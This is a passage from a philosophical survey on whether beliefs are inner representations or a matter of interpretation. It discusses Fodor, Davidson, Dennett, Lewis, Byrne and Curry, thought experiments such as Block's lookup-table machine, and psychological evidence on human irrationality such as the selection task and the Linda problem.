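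The first two experiments are good evidence that people have structured representations. To conclude that beliefs *are* such representations, we also need the principle that a belief is whatever best explains the scientific generalisations about belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this principle. They also accept that our ordinary yes-or-no judgements about what someone believes will often fail, because people store, retrieve and change representations without noticing. An interpretationist will ask why we should use the word "belief" for something that everyday ascriptions track so badly.

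### Charity as a rule of thumb

Representationalists can easily explain why we should look for readings that make sense of people. If Sydney's inner sentences mostly come from perception, and mostly combine with her desires as they should, then the most sensible reading of her will usually be correct, but not always. Lewis once found that he had believed that a street and a railway line were parallel, and also that they ran in quite different directions. An interpreter who insisted on consistency would have denied that he believed all of this. On the representationalist view she would have been wrong, because he had stored all these beliefs, though he had never used them together.

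Fodor and Ernest Lepore turned this way of thinking against Davidson. Davidson asked what a radical interpreter would have to assume, and drew conclusions about the nature of belief. Fodor and Lepore replied that we have no reason to think that radical interpretation is possible. Children do learn their first language, and linguists do learn the languages of strangers, but neither starts with as little as Davidson's interpreter. Children may be born with much of what they need, and linguists already know a good deal about human beings and other languages. The success of either doesn't show that anyone could succeed with the evidence that Davidson allows. (His admission in 1994 that some languages might not be radically interpretable came in a reply to them.)

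Even if radical interpretation were possible, and possible only with charity, this might show only what interpreters have to assume, and not what determines an agent's beliefs. A palaeontologist rebuilding a skeleton from loose bones has to assume that the animal was put together roughly as living animals are, but her assumption did not determine the animal's shape.

Davidson's better argument was that beliefs would have no definite content without other people. To answer it, representationalists need to say what makes one of Sydney's inner sentences mean that there is beer in the fridge rather than milk. If they said that the best interpretation gives it that meaning, they would concede much of what Lewis wants. Fodor hoped to explain meaning by causal connections between inner symbols and things in the world, without relying on interpreters. Speaks examines several theories of this kind,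 including Fodor's, and argues that they all fail, so this is the least secure part of the representationalist's case.

### The queen that came out early

Dennett made a well-known objection in his 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing inside the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

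For example, suppose a chess program rates positions higher when its pieces can move to more squares. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to four squares. From h5, it could move to thirteen. Bringing a knight out to f3 only increases the number of squares it can move to from three to five. The program will therefore tend to send its queen out early, although it has no rule about queens.

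Dennett thought the designer had correctly described something that emerged from the program's workings. He saw no reason to expect our talk about people's beliefs to match their inner workings any more directly.

In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fodor's distinction between representations and the rules for manipulating them. The chess program has to represent the position on the board but not every rule it conforms to, and it never consults a rule about bringing out the queen. Representationalism requires the program to represent a rule explicitly only if it consults that rule to produce a move. People also follow rules of logic that they have never formulated. They could hardly consult every rule they follow, because they would need further rules for applying each one.

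This shows that the program is not a counterexample to Fodor's account of how thinking works, but it leaves open whether the designer ascribed a belief. Suppose a man's friends say, "He thinks he has to apologise for everything." He may never have had this thought, and he might deny it, but it helps explain why he has just apologised when he did nothing wrong. If his friends are ascribing a belief, then some beliefs that explain behaviour have no inner sentence. Fodor can't treat this belief like the one about elephants on Jupiter, which has no effect on what someone does until the question comes up. He can say that the man only has a habit, but then we don't always ascribe a belief when we say "he thinks that".

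Either way, the example is a problem for representationalism rather than for the belief-first view in general, because the program would have lost its queen just as often if nobody had commented on it.

### Belief without inner sentences

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, so he can count the apologetic man as a believer without looking for a sentence in his head. The man only has to match the stereotype of someone with that belief well enough. Older dispositionalists often concentrated on behaviour, but his stereotypes also include feelings and inferences. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to conclude that there is beer in the house. In a passage that Downes (2025) quotes, Schwitzgebel complains that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture".

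Schwitzgebel thinks his theory better handles cases in which someone only partly believes something. Suppose a man reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed. The next day he drives towards the bridge as usual, and remembers the email only when he is nearly there. Did he believe the bridge was closed when he set out? Schwitzgebel says that once we have described all the man's dispositions, there is nothing more to find out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that he had stored the information and failed to retrieve it. Their answer better explains what went wrong, but it doesn't obviously settle whether we should say that he believed it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also side with the representationalists, and argue that Schwitzgebel's changes to the older theory do not rescue it.

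Posłajko objected that Curry had added interpretation to a theory that works without it. A glass is fragile whether or not anyone thinks so, and Sydney likewise seems to have her dispositions regardless of what anyone thinks. People may well use models to ascribe beliefs, but that is compatible with almost any account of what beliefs are.

Curry replied that Schwitzgebel's definition involves observers, because a stereotype is a kind of model. If believing is just matching a stereotype, there would be no beliefs without stereotypes. But this depends on how we read the definition. Suppose the police publish a drawing of a suspect, and a man matches it. He couldn't have matched the drawing before the artist made it, but he already had that face. Similarly, our stereotypes may simply pick out certain dispositions. If believing is having *those* dispositions, people could have had beliefs before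 anyone had a stereotype.

Curry's stronger argument was that only an inner state or somebody's model could make certain dispositions belong together as one belief. In one of his examples, Delia believes that her mug contains hot coffee. She is disposed to blow on the coffee, and also to sneeze if she puts the mug down next to a vase of daisies. Something has to explain why only the first disposition is part of her belief.

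Ruth Barcan Marcus gave another answer, which Curry rejects. She proposed that to believe something is to be disposed, given your desires, needs and circumstances, to act as if it were so. Blowing on the coffee makes sense for Delia if the coffee is hot, while sneezing does nothing for her either way, so Marcus's proposal separates the two without reference to anyone's model. Curry objects that it is too imprecise to deal with people who have only some of the relevant dispositions. He may be right, but an imprecise boundary need not depend on observers. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet whether a man is bald doesn't depend on anyone observing him.

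Speaks has a different proposal for creatures that use language, which is that their beliefs depend partly on how they are disposed to use the sentences of their public language and on what those sentences mean. The community therefore helps fix beliefs through the meanings of its words, without anyone having to ascribe them. He acknowledges a risk of circularity, since the meanings of words may depend in turn on what speakers believe.

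### Two things called belief

In *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Curry (2021) tries to reconcile the two sides. He thinks philosophers use "belief" for two things. A *cognitive state of belief* is an inner state that some cognitive scientists posit to explain how a mind works. An *attitude of belief* is what people ascribe to one another in everyday life. Representationalists may be right about cognitive states, and interpretationists would be right about attitudes.

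Curry compares this with colour. A physicist can measure how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. But two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and one picture can look different to different people. In the 2010s a photograph of a dress became famous because about 60 per cent of people saw the dress as white and gold and about 30 per cent as blue and black. Curry suggests that we can study both how surfaces reflect light and the colours we perceive, which exist only in relation to perceivers.

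He argues that beliefs and inner states fail to match in the same two ways. Delia, her three-year-old son Roger and the barista Mo all believe that there is hot coffee in the mug. Mo represents it as a Guatemalan roast at 196°F, while Roger has only a rough idea of heat and thinks that any drinking vessel is a mug. The three share an attitude, but they don't seem to share any single inner state. Conversely, two people can agree about all of someone's dispositions and still ascribe different beliefs to her. In Curry's version of the story of Ella, Jones, unlike Brown, is convinced that evolution has made it impossible for anyone to believe that they ought to kill themselves.

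The café example shows that people with different inner states can share a belief, but not that the belief depends on anyone who ascribes it. Similarly, bats and bees fly by different means, but both fly whether or not anyone is watching. The example of Ella does make belief depend on ascribers, but only if neither Jones nor Brown is mistaken, and Jones's theory about evolution seems like it could be. Curry answers that even flawed everyday models fix attitudes, but this is the claim his opponents deny. We could therefore accept that "belief" has two uses and still think that its everyday use refers to dispositions people have whether or not anyone ascribes beliefs to them.

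Representationalists who accepted the settlement would give up Fodor's hope for a scientific psychology that vindicates our ordinary explanations of what people do. Fodor once wrote that if our ordinary beliefs and desires did not literally cause what we do, "it's the end of the world". But if Curry is right, a scientist who found Sydney's inner sentence about beer would not have found what her flatmate was talking about.

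Interpretationists would have to stop claiming that their theory covers everything that deserves to be called belief. Creatures that never ascribed beliefs to one another could still have the cognitive kind of belief. Curry also says that attitudes do not contribute directly to the workings of the believer's mind, so the flatmate, in explaining Sydney's walk, would not be citing what produced it. Davidson could hardly have agreed, since he thought the beliefs we ascribe to one another are causes.

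Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, gives a reason to doubt that the two uses are so separate. He argues that cognitive scientists use a concept of belief that philosophers abstracted from everyday talk. Developmental psychologists rely on it, sometimes under other names, when they ask whether infants can represent what other people believe. Moore accepts that further research may refine the concept, or even split it into several, but thinks the present evidence doesn't require this. If he is right, the scientist and the flatmate may be talking about the same state of Sydney's, though the scientist would describe it in more detail.

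## Can beliefs and the best interpretation come apart?

If Sydney's beliefs consist in how an interpreter would read her, then the interpreter can't miss a belief she has or credit her with one she lacks. Belief-first philosophers expect both kinds of mismatch, because even an excellent observer can fail to find something out. We can therefore test the constitution claim by looking for mismatches.

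### A match we could know about from an armchair

Byrne frames the test in terms of judgement-dependence. A concept is judgement-dependent if we can know, without observation, that it applies to exactly the things we would apply it to under ideal conditions. His example is moral goodness. Many people doubt that there could be moral facts that nobody, however fair and well informed, would ever recognise. If they are right, perhaps a state of affairs is good if and only if an ideally impartial human being would judge it good. Height is not judgement-dependent, because although the best surveyors may be right about every mountain over 8,000 metres, we can't know that just by thinking about what height is.

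"Ideal conditions" can't simply mean whatever conditions guarantee a correct answer. Otherwise the height of mountains would be judgement-dependent too, since anyone guaranteed to be right about it would trivially be right. The same restriction applies to Byrne's formula. On that formula, someone believes something if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to ascribe that belief to them. The interpreter may know that Sydney is sweating, that her ears have gone red, and other facts of the kind people treat as evidence, but not what she believes.

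Byrne sees why someone might want the formula to be true. It would explain why beliefs can't vary independently of the physical world, without defining belief in physical terms. Suppose two people are physically identical and live in physically identical surroundings. An ideal interpreter would surely ascribe the same beliefs to both, so if her verdicts match the facts, they have the same beliefs.

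If an ideal interpreter's verdicts fixed what people believe, the verdicts and the beliefs could never differ. A single mismatch would therefore refute the claim that that interpreter's verdicts constitute belief.

### Beliefs the interpreter would miss

Byrne's objections affect Dennett's interpreter and Davidson's differently. Dennett's interpreter, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, relies on everyday methods, so she has to watch the person, if only on film. Nobody could use those methods to tell what Sydney believed from a list of her movements, just as nobody could tell whether a painting was beautiful from a list of its patches of colour. Davidson's radical interpreter works from records, so she could stay in her laboratory or even live in another possible world.

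A believer might give off rays that confuse any Homely Interpreter nearby. He would have plenty of beliefs, but she would miss many of them. We can't solve this problem by asking how she would interpret him without the rays, because it might be a law of nature that some of his beliefs produce them, in which case he would have different beliefs without the rays.

Another believer might be invisible, or too small for any microscope to show. We could give the interpreter extraordinary powers of perception, but she is a believer herself, so we would have to allow that other believers could have such powers too. One of them might be sure, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. If a Homely Interpreter started to observe him, however discreetly, he would notice and change his mind. So he has a belief that she could never observe him holding.

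These creatures are far-fetched, but we are supposed to be able to know the formula by reflection alone, and reflection doesn't rule them out. They refute the formula for the Homely Interpreter. They don't refute it for the radical interpreter if she can work entirely from records, though Byrne regards allowing her to do so as a concession to Davidson. In a 1992 paper, Davidson argued that nobody could meet all the conditions for being interpretable unless someone actually interpreted him. If that means the interpreter must be present, these creatures are a problem for Davidson too.

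Crispin Wright's work suggests a way to repair the formula, by moving the interpreter to the front:

If there were an ideal interpreter appropriately informed about *x*, *x* would believe that *p* if and only if the interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that belief to *x*.

The original formula compares what someone believes now with what an interpreter would say if she were there. The new one compares his beliefs and her verdicts in the same imagined situation. If she were there, the man who is sure that nobody is observing him would no longer be sure, and she would see that he wasn't. But the new formula doesn't cover what people believe when nobody is interpreting them, a limitation Wright himself noticed. It also fails for the believer with the rays, because they would confuse any interpreter who was there and she would get him wrong.

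Wright developed this kind of formula for intentions, with the subject as her own judge. As Hossein Khani, in *Intention and Judgment-Dependence*, explains, the idea is that a woman who has the concept of intention, isn't deceiving herself and is attending to the question intends to do something if and only if she judges that she does. (Hossein Khani thinks that Davidson's own view is closer to this than to the one Byrne attributes to him.) Wright did not think that such a match was enough to show that her judgements fix her intentions, because she might simply be good at detecting them. He set four conditions:

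1. We can know about the match by reflection alone.
2. The ideal conditions are not just whatever it takes to be right.
3. We can state those conditions without assuming anything about what she intends.
4. Nothing explains the match better than the hypothesis that her judgements fix the facts.

### The rabbit again

The walker needs no special powers to recognise a rabbit, give no sign of it and soon forget it. If the two interpreters know only what people actually do, neither can discover her belief about the rabbit. The same is true of her beliefs about philosophy. Byrne imagines her concluding that Quine is badly mistaken and being too embarrassed ever to let anyone know.

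An interpreter who looked inside her head might find an image of a rabbit on her retina, and even a bulb labelled "rabbit" that lit up at the right moment. The bulb may light up only when she has the belief, but we would have to discover that by investigating brains, so we could not know by reflection that this interpreter would succeed.

An interpreter who knew what the walker *would* have done, such as telling a hunter about the rabbit, might do better. But we can't tell the interpreter what the walker would have *believed* in other situations, because that would take facts about belief for granted, and it is often harder to know what someone would have believed than what she does believe. We could instead describe only how the walker would have moved and what sounds she would have made, but then Byrne's earlier complaint that ordinary observers and anthropologists have no such knowledge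 would apply.

Byrne is slightly unfair to Davidson here. The fully informed interpreter in Davidson's 1983 essay does know what would cause a speaker to assent to any sentence, and Hossein Khani quotes William Child as allowing such an interpreter to know what the subject would do and say in various situations. This interpreter could find the rabbit belief if she chose carefully which situations to imagine. It would not help to imagine someone pointing at the grass and asking the walker what was there, because the walker would then see the rabbit even if she had missed it before.

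An interpreter who knows all this, however, is no longer needed. We could instead adopt something like Lewis's theory, on which the walker's beliefs are whatever the principles of interpretation assign to someone with her dispositions. Byrne objects only to bringing in somebody's judgement, not to the idea that people's dispositions settle what they believe.

Language causes a further problem, because an interpreter who doesn't understand Chinese will miss many of the beliefs of people who speak only Chinese. We can't simply stipulate that she knows Chinese, since that would give her much of what she is supposed to find out. And it isn't obvious that an idealised English speaker in China, with only everyday methods of interpretation, would be bound to learn the language.

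Davidson's interpreter has better methods for this. Davidson thought that meaning is essentially public, and Byrne reconstructs an argument from this claim that the interpreter must succeed. According to this argument, other people can know what a speaker means, and they know it by observing behaviour, so anyone could learn the language by observing the speaker's behaviour. Byrne replies that two people who already share a language may have good reason to think they share it, since their conversations go smoothly, even if no outsider could learn it from them. And even if every language could be learned from *some* speaker, it might not be possible to learn this speaker's language from him, since he may hardly ever talk.

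### Readings with no belief behind them

An interpretationist might give up half the formula and hold only that the agent has every belief the ideal interpreter ascribes, although she may miss some. Byrne thinks this is still too strong. A man looks at a cup in good light, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. Any observer would say he believes there is a cup there, but he may think somebody is tricking him with a clever illusion and be pretending to fall for it. To rule this out, the interpreter must again know what he would have done in other circumstances.

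In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent, because they process information differently. He imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as theirs has, and types the next line. It would converse as well as a person does, but it never works anything out, and any intelligence its remarks display belongs to the programmers.

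Block was writing about intelligence, but the same machine raises a question about belief. It only matches one string of letters with another. Yet if it typed that Paris is north of Madrid, a clever interpreter who knew everything it would ever type might credit it with a good knowledge of geography.

In Christopher Peacocke's example, as Byrne describes it, someone has removed a human being's brain, and a computer on Mars controls the body. The computer stores an enormous but finite list of what a typical human being with a given history would do in response to a given stimulus. The Body, as Peacocke calls it, therefore behaves just like a person, but Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs or desires and is merely a "Martian marionette".

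Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, and an interpretationist could reject it. Dennett defines a believer as anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance, which seems to include both the machine and the Body. But most people who hear how the machine works become much less inclined to say that it knows where Paris is. It is awkward for a theory based on our practice of ascribing beliefs if people who know more about the machine ascribe fewer beliefs to it.

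Another reply, which Byrne thinks is open to interpretationists, is to tell the interpreter about anything inside a system that would disqualify it from having beliefs. He considers the complication that she might also need to know whether the Martians who built the computer can think. If they turned out to be puppets of Venusians, and the Venusians of Plutonians, she might never reach a verdict. Byrne suggests that the Martians don't matter. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the Body's skull, our opinion of the Body's mental life should stay the same.

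This seems right, but the computer would still be choosing movements from a list, so Peacocke's case becomes very similar to Block's. The interpreter has to know that the system produces its behaviour this way and treat that as disqualifying, but Davidson and Dennett both thought that she never needed to look inside the head. A belief-first philosopher will add that if the wrong inner process can prevent something from having beliefs, then having beliefs depends partly on what goes on inside, however anyone interprets it. The interpretationist can accept this and insist that interpretation still settles *which* beliefs a qualified system has, but her theory is then only part of an account of belief.

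A third reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose there were only 1,000 sensible things for the human to type at each turn. After thirty turns there would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations to prepare for, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that could talk for an hour would have to produce its replies in a way that needs less storage, perhaps by keeping track of what the conversation was about.

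This is a good reason not to worry about meeting such a machine, but it doesn't help the constitution claim. We learned that the universe is too small for one from physics rather than from reflection on the concept of belief. The reply also treats good conversation as a sign that something suitable is going on inside the speaker. That supports the evidence rule by explaining why interpretation is so reliable, but it suggests that what goes on inside is what makes the speaker a believer.

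Finally, Byrne notes that an interpretationist could fall back on a weaker claim: an ideal interpreter would never be wrong in judging that something has a mind, though she might be wrong about its particular beliefs. He thinks it would be very hard to find a convincing counterexample to a suitably developed version of this claim. But even if it is true, it doesn't explain what fixes Sydney's belief about the beer.

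### Who interprets the interpreter?

An interpreter who concludes that Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge has formed a belief of her own. If having a belief always consists in being interpretable by somebody, then the interpreter's belief consists in her being interpretable by a second interpreter, who needs a third, and so on. Kriegel (2010) argues in *Interpretation* that interpretationism leads either to a regress or to a circle. The regress is like an endless queue in which each person has a ticket only because the person behind passed one forward. This explains how any particular person got a ticket, but not why there are any tickets in the queue.

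This doesn't refute Byrne's formula, which claims only that belief and interpretation match. The constitution claim faces a more serious problem. Wright's version for intentions at least explains one kind of state by another, since judging that you intend to do something is not itself an intention. The same approach to belief would explain a belief by a further belief. Williams, quoted in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, thought the constitution claim would lead Dennett into "a morass of circularities", and therefore read him as describing how we ascribe beliefs rather than what they are. *Hutto and Satne on Content and Intentionality* (2015) also argues that Dennett can't explain what it is to adopt the intentional stance without circularity.

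Tad Zawidzki answers on Dennett's behalf that the intentional stance applies to itself. Interpreting people is something people do, and it shows up as a pattern in their behaviour that others can detect by taking the stance towards them. We may have to mention interpreters to say which patterns we mean, but ultimately there are only patterns of behaviour and dispositions to behave.

This removes the circle if the patterns exist whether or not anyone could detect them. But then Sydney's belief doesn't depend on an interpreter, who only helps us say what kind of pattern it is. If a pattern becomes a belief only because an interpreter could detect it, we still can't explain how there could be a first interpreter, since interpreters need beliefs of their own.

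Curry has another reply to the regress, because he distinguishes the beliefs we ascribe in everyday life from the inner states that cognitive scientists posit. He could say that an ascriber's model of a believer is one of those inner states and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so the regress would stop at the first ascriber. This is coherent, but it means that minds with inner models came before interpretation, and that interpretation explains only one of the two things called belief.

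### Curry's answer to the dilemma

Posłajko turns Byrne's objections into a dilemma about who the interpreter is. If she is ideal, she needs so much knowledge to get everyone right that she has almost nothing in common with the people who actually ascribe beliefs. If she is an ordinary person whose verdicts fix the facts, she can't be wrong. For example, Sydney's flatmate would make it true that Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge just by judging that she does. But people often misjudge one another's beliefs.

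Curry rejects both options' assumption that beliefs depend on somebody's *judgements*. He thinks they depend on ascribers' models, and people are often wrong about who fits their models, as Nadia was about George. He also cites the story of Polyphemus, the Cyclops whom Odysseus blinds after giving his name as Nobody. Another Cyclops might misunderstand Polyphemus's complaint and conclude that he believes nobody has wounded him. There may be nothing wrong with the second Cyclops's model of someone who believes this, but Polyphemus doesn't fit it, because he believes that somebody called Nobody has wounded him.

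Curry's theory requires an actual ascriber with an actual model, but she doesn't have to interpret anyone, so the theory can also account for Byrne's cases of hidden belief. The man who is sure that nobody is observing him can fit someone's model of a person with that belief, even if nobody observes him. The walker can fit a model of someone who has seen a rabbit, because she is disposed to give an honest, helpful answer to any hunter who asks. Block's machine will not fit a model that includes ways of thinking and feeling, but Curry has to say that it believes Paris is north of Madrid relative to anyone whose model includes only what people say and do.

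Posłajko accepts that this allows for mistakes. His complaint is that "model-dependence" is only a name for the relation that Curry needs to explain. Even if the priest and the deacon are each right about the parishioner relative to his own model, it doesn't follow that their models help to constitute her belief. Posłajko points to John MacFarlane's view that the truth of some statements about the future is relative to the context from which we assess them. One can accept that view without thinking that the future depends on the people assessing it. (Curry prefers a different definition of relativism, but Posłajko thinks it is too general to explain the dependence.)

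Curry holds that a world without interpreters would contain no beliefs. This seems to conflict with the history of our species, since our ancestors presumably had to believe things before they could evolve the ability to ascribe beliefs. Curry replies that when we picture those ancestors as believers, we are applying our own models to them. They did have beliefs relative to our models, but if we set those models aside, we can equally well imagine that they had only dispositions.

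This is consistent, but it has a strange result. Suppose an early human who lived before anyone could interpret anyone went to a river because she believed there was water there. On Curry's view, she had that belief only relative to people who would not exist until much later. If they had never evolved, she would have gone to the river in the same way and because of the same inner causes, but without believing anything. Posłajko notes that we can see by reflection that nothing would be nutritious if no organism could get nourishment from it. Reflection doesn't similarly show that this woman needed descendants to have a belief.

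### What would decide the matter

These cases count heavily against any constitution claim on which a perfected everyday observer fixes what people believe. They also count against Davidson's interpreter if she has only people's actual speech and behaviour as evidence, and if she has more, she seems unnecessary. Mölder's community does better, because its members need not observe anyone. But he defines a canonical ascription partly by what would happen if someone made it, which revives a version of Byrne's problem. A man with astonishing powers might believe that nobody is ascribing any beliefs to him. If someone ascribed this belief to him, he would notice and stop believing it, and the ascription would need revising. Mölder could probably avoid this by asking whether the ascription fits the man as he is now, but that would bring his view closer to Lewis's.

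Lewis's theory survives all the cases. It needs no interpreter, so it avoids the problems that arise when an interpreter can be confused or must have beliefs of her own. It also gives Lewis a reason to deny that Block's machine has beliefs, since he takes beliefs to be inner states that play certain roles. Nothing in the machine seems to play the role of believing that Paris is north of Madrid, rather than just marking its place in a stored conversation. Curry's theory also survives if one accepts the story about the early human.

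A belief-first philosopher can agree with Lewis about every case of this kind, so more of them will not help us decide whether either theory is true. Wright's fourth condition is more useful. If beliefs always match the best interpretation, the belief-first philosopher can explain the match simply, by saying that the best interpretation is the one that correctly describes what people believe. To give a better explanation, Lewis would have to show that Sydney's inner state is a belief about beer only because of its place in the best interpretation of her. His case would be much stronger if every attempt to use causal connections with the world to explain why it is a belief about beer failed, as Speaks thinks the existing attempts do. Curry would have to show that only an ascriber's model could make a collection of dispositions count as one belief.

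## Must a believer be rational enough to make sense of?

Suppose Sydney says there is beer in the fridge but denies that there is anything in it to drink. When she wants a beer, she looks in the bath. When somebody shows her that the fridge is empty, she isn't surprised and still says there is beer in it. Each of these oddities might have an explanation, but the more of them there are, the harder it is to say that she has even a confused belief about beer, and eventually we would stop thinking that she has any belief about it.

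This is the holism that Davidson relied on, and it implies that nobody could be massively irrational. If we take away all of Sydney's sensible inferences and actions, she has no beliefs left to be irrational about. Dennett was more concerned with prediction. If we couldn't assume that Sydney would put her beliefs and desires together, knowing them wouldn't help us predict what she would do.

Lewis reached a similar conclusion from his definition of belief. As Smithies, Lennon and Samuels reconstruct his reasoning in *Delusions and Madmen*, a belief is whatever plays the role that beliefs have in folk psychology, and according to folk psychology, people have "a modicum of rationality", so anyone with beliefs must have that modicum. This argument doesn't mention an interpreter, so a functionalist who thinks that beliefs come before ascriptions could accept it. It therefore supports the conceptual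 claim about belief but not the constitution claim.

Proposals differ on how much rationality a believer needs. *Full rationality* requires Sydney to believe everything that follows from her beliefs, never contradict herself, and always act accordingly. *Local coherence* requires only that each belief fit with the beliefs and actions most closely connected to it. If Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, she must look there when she wants one, but she may contradict herself about religion. *Understandability*, the weakest standard, requires only that someone who knew Sydney's history and experience could see how a person could come to hold each of her beliefs, even one that fits badly with the rest of what she thinks and does.

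Nobody is fully rational. One way to check whether a set of statements could all be true is to go through every combination of true and false for the simple claims they contain. For 100 simple claims there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years. Quicker methods often work, but Smithies and colleagues think perfect rationality is beyond any finite creature. Someone who holds that believers must be rational might therefore require this only for problems small enough for them to solve. But psychologists who study reasoning find that people go wrong even on very small problems.

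### Four cards and a bank teller

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a version of the *selection task*, which the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Students see four cards, each with either its left or right half masked. The rule is that any card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The students have to say which masked halves they must see to find out whether these four cards obey the rule.

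| Card | What the students can see | Do they need to see the other half? |
|---|---|---|
| a | A circle on the left | Yes, because the right half might have no circle |
| b | No circle on the left | No, because the rule doesn't apply to this card |
| c | A circle on the right | No, because the rule allows anything on the left |
| d | No circle on the right | Yes, because a circle on the left would break the rule |

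Only 5 of 128 university students gave the right answer, a and d. The most common wrong answers were a and c together, and a alone. People do much better with some familiar rules. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly.

Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird then uncovered cards a and d for students who had asked only for a. There was a circle under each mask. Many of the students agreed that card d broke the rule but still insisted that they had needed to see only card a.

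Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar failure with probability. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because among any hundred women who fit the description, the feminist bank tellers could not outnumber the bank tellers.

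In a related experiment, one group judged how likely a person was to be a lawyer and how likely the person was to be a Republican, and another judged how likely the same person was to be a Republican lawyer. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge by resemblance and take an average. Someone who gives a man a 10 per cent chance of being a lawyer and a 70 per cent chance of being a Republican might then give him a 40 per cent chance of being both, though the chance of both can't be more than 10 per cent.

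Psychologists have replicated the card and Linda results many times. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet point out in *Rethinking Rationality* that people make systematic errors of this kind even without fatigue, drugs or strong emotion.

### Is a bad reasoner still a believer?

Stich thinks the card experiment refutes the view that believers must be fully rational. Some of the students clearly believe that they need to see a and c, and they defend this vigorously. They also understand the question, so we can't explain their answer as a misunderstanding.

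His target was Dennett, who had written that when someone's avowals contradict one another "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". One can defend this by treating rationality as an ideal that people approximate. When someone falls short of it, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes, and we have to explain the lapse from the design stance or the physical stance.

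In an earlier essay, reprinted in *Collected Papers, Volume 1* (2011), Stich had objected that this would prevent us from giving many ordinary explanations. For example, an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid that he knew was there and could see through the window. To explain his mistake, we have to say that he had this belief but failed to use it. Similarly, when a boy at a lemonade stand gives us two cents too little, we first suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents.

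Dennett's emphasis on prediction doesn't help him here either. A psychologist who expects most students to choose a and c, or a alone, will predict their answers much better than one who expects them to reason correctly. If we should ascribe whatever predicts best, we should sometimes ascribe bad reasoning.

Dennett was also willing to lower the standard, so that someone could be rational without being perfectly consistent. This is easier to defend, but he then has to say how low the standard can go. Stich finds in Dennett the suggestion of an argument that natural selection guarantees a fairly high standard, and he considers it. According to this argument, creatures with true beliefs cope better with their surroundings, so evolution should have given us ways of reasoning that generally lead to the truth.

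Stich replies with an experiment on rats. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, followed by enough radiation to make them ill. After one episode the rats avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found that this happened even when the radiation came 12 hours later. If we treat the rats as believing that the food made them ill, they were wrong. They may usually be wrong in the wild too, but avoiding the food could still benefit them. Suppose that food causes one illness in ten, and that a rat loses 1 unit by avoiding a harmless food and 100 by eating a poisonous one again. A rat that ate the suspect food would lose 10 units on average, so it does better to avoid the food, even though the food is harmless nine times out of ten. Dennett, writing later with Ryan McKay in *The evolution of misbelief*, called it only a "default presumption" that true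 beliefs are adaptive.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended human reason differently in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). As Stich explains the argument, we derive our standards of good reasoning from people's intuitions about particular inferences, by looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason would start with the same intuitions, treat them the same way, and so arrive at the same principles. Cohen concludes that this underlying ability, or *competence*, must be faultless in normal people, and that their mistakes are failures of *performance*, like the ungrammatical sentences that fluent speakers sometimes produce.

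Stich objects that people may differ in reasoning as much as in dialect. Cohen would then have to say whose competence sets the standard. If each person's own competence sets it, a stupid inference is correct for anyone disposed to make it. If the majority's sets it, a mistake becomes correct when enough people make it. Stich thinks that we defer to experts, which is why someone who finds a principle of statistics counterintuitive may still accept that he was wrong. Smithies and colleagues add that they can't think of any current research programme that explains all these errors as slips of performance, because the errors are too systematic. Even if Cohen were right, he would have shown only that normal human beings are good at reasoning, not that anything with beliefs has to be.

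However, the experiments do not show that people are massively irrational. Psychologists who stress our mistakes accept that the mental shortcuts behind them often give reasonable answers. Their more optimistic opponents think we have evolved special skills, such as detecting cheats, but agree that we often go wrong on problems those skills don't suit. Belief can't require full rationality, but it might require a lower standard of it.

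Local coherence is also hard to defend as a requirement on every belief. The students who agreed that card d broke the rule, but still thought they had not needed to see it, failed to connect two beliefs they held at the same time about the same card. Stich describes another experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Regardless of their answers, the experimenters told some that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly. Afterwards they explained the trick and showed each person the sheet that had assigned him to succeed or fail. Those who had "succeeded" still rated their own ability well above how those who had been "average" rated theirs. A defender could require only that *most* of a person's beliefs fit with closely related ones, and these experiments don't count against that.

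The results are awkward for Lewis, who thought that the principles that define belief are platitudes everyone knows, and that scientific discoveries must not change them. The experiments surprised people, which suggests that we are less rational than folk psychology implies. If so, we might not meet the definition. Lewis could reply that a state needs only to come near enough to playing the role of belief. This lets us count as having beliefs, but it leaves the required amount of rationality very vague.

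### The wife who seems to be an impostor

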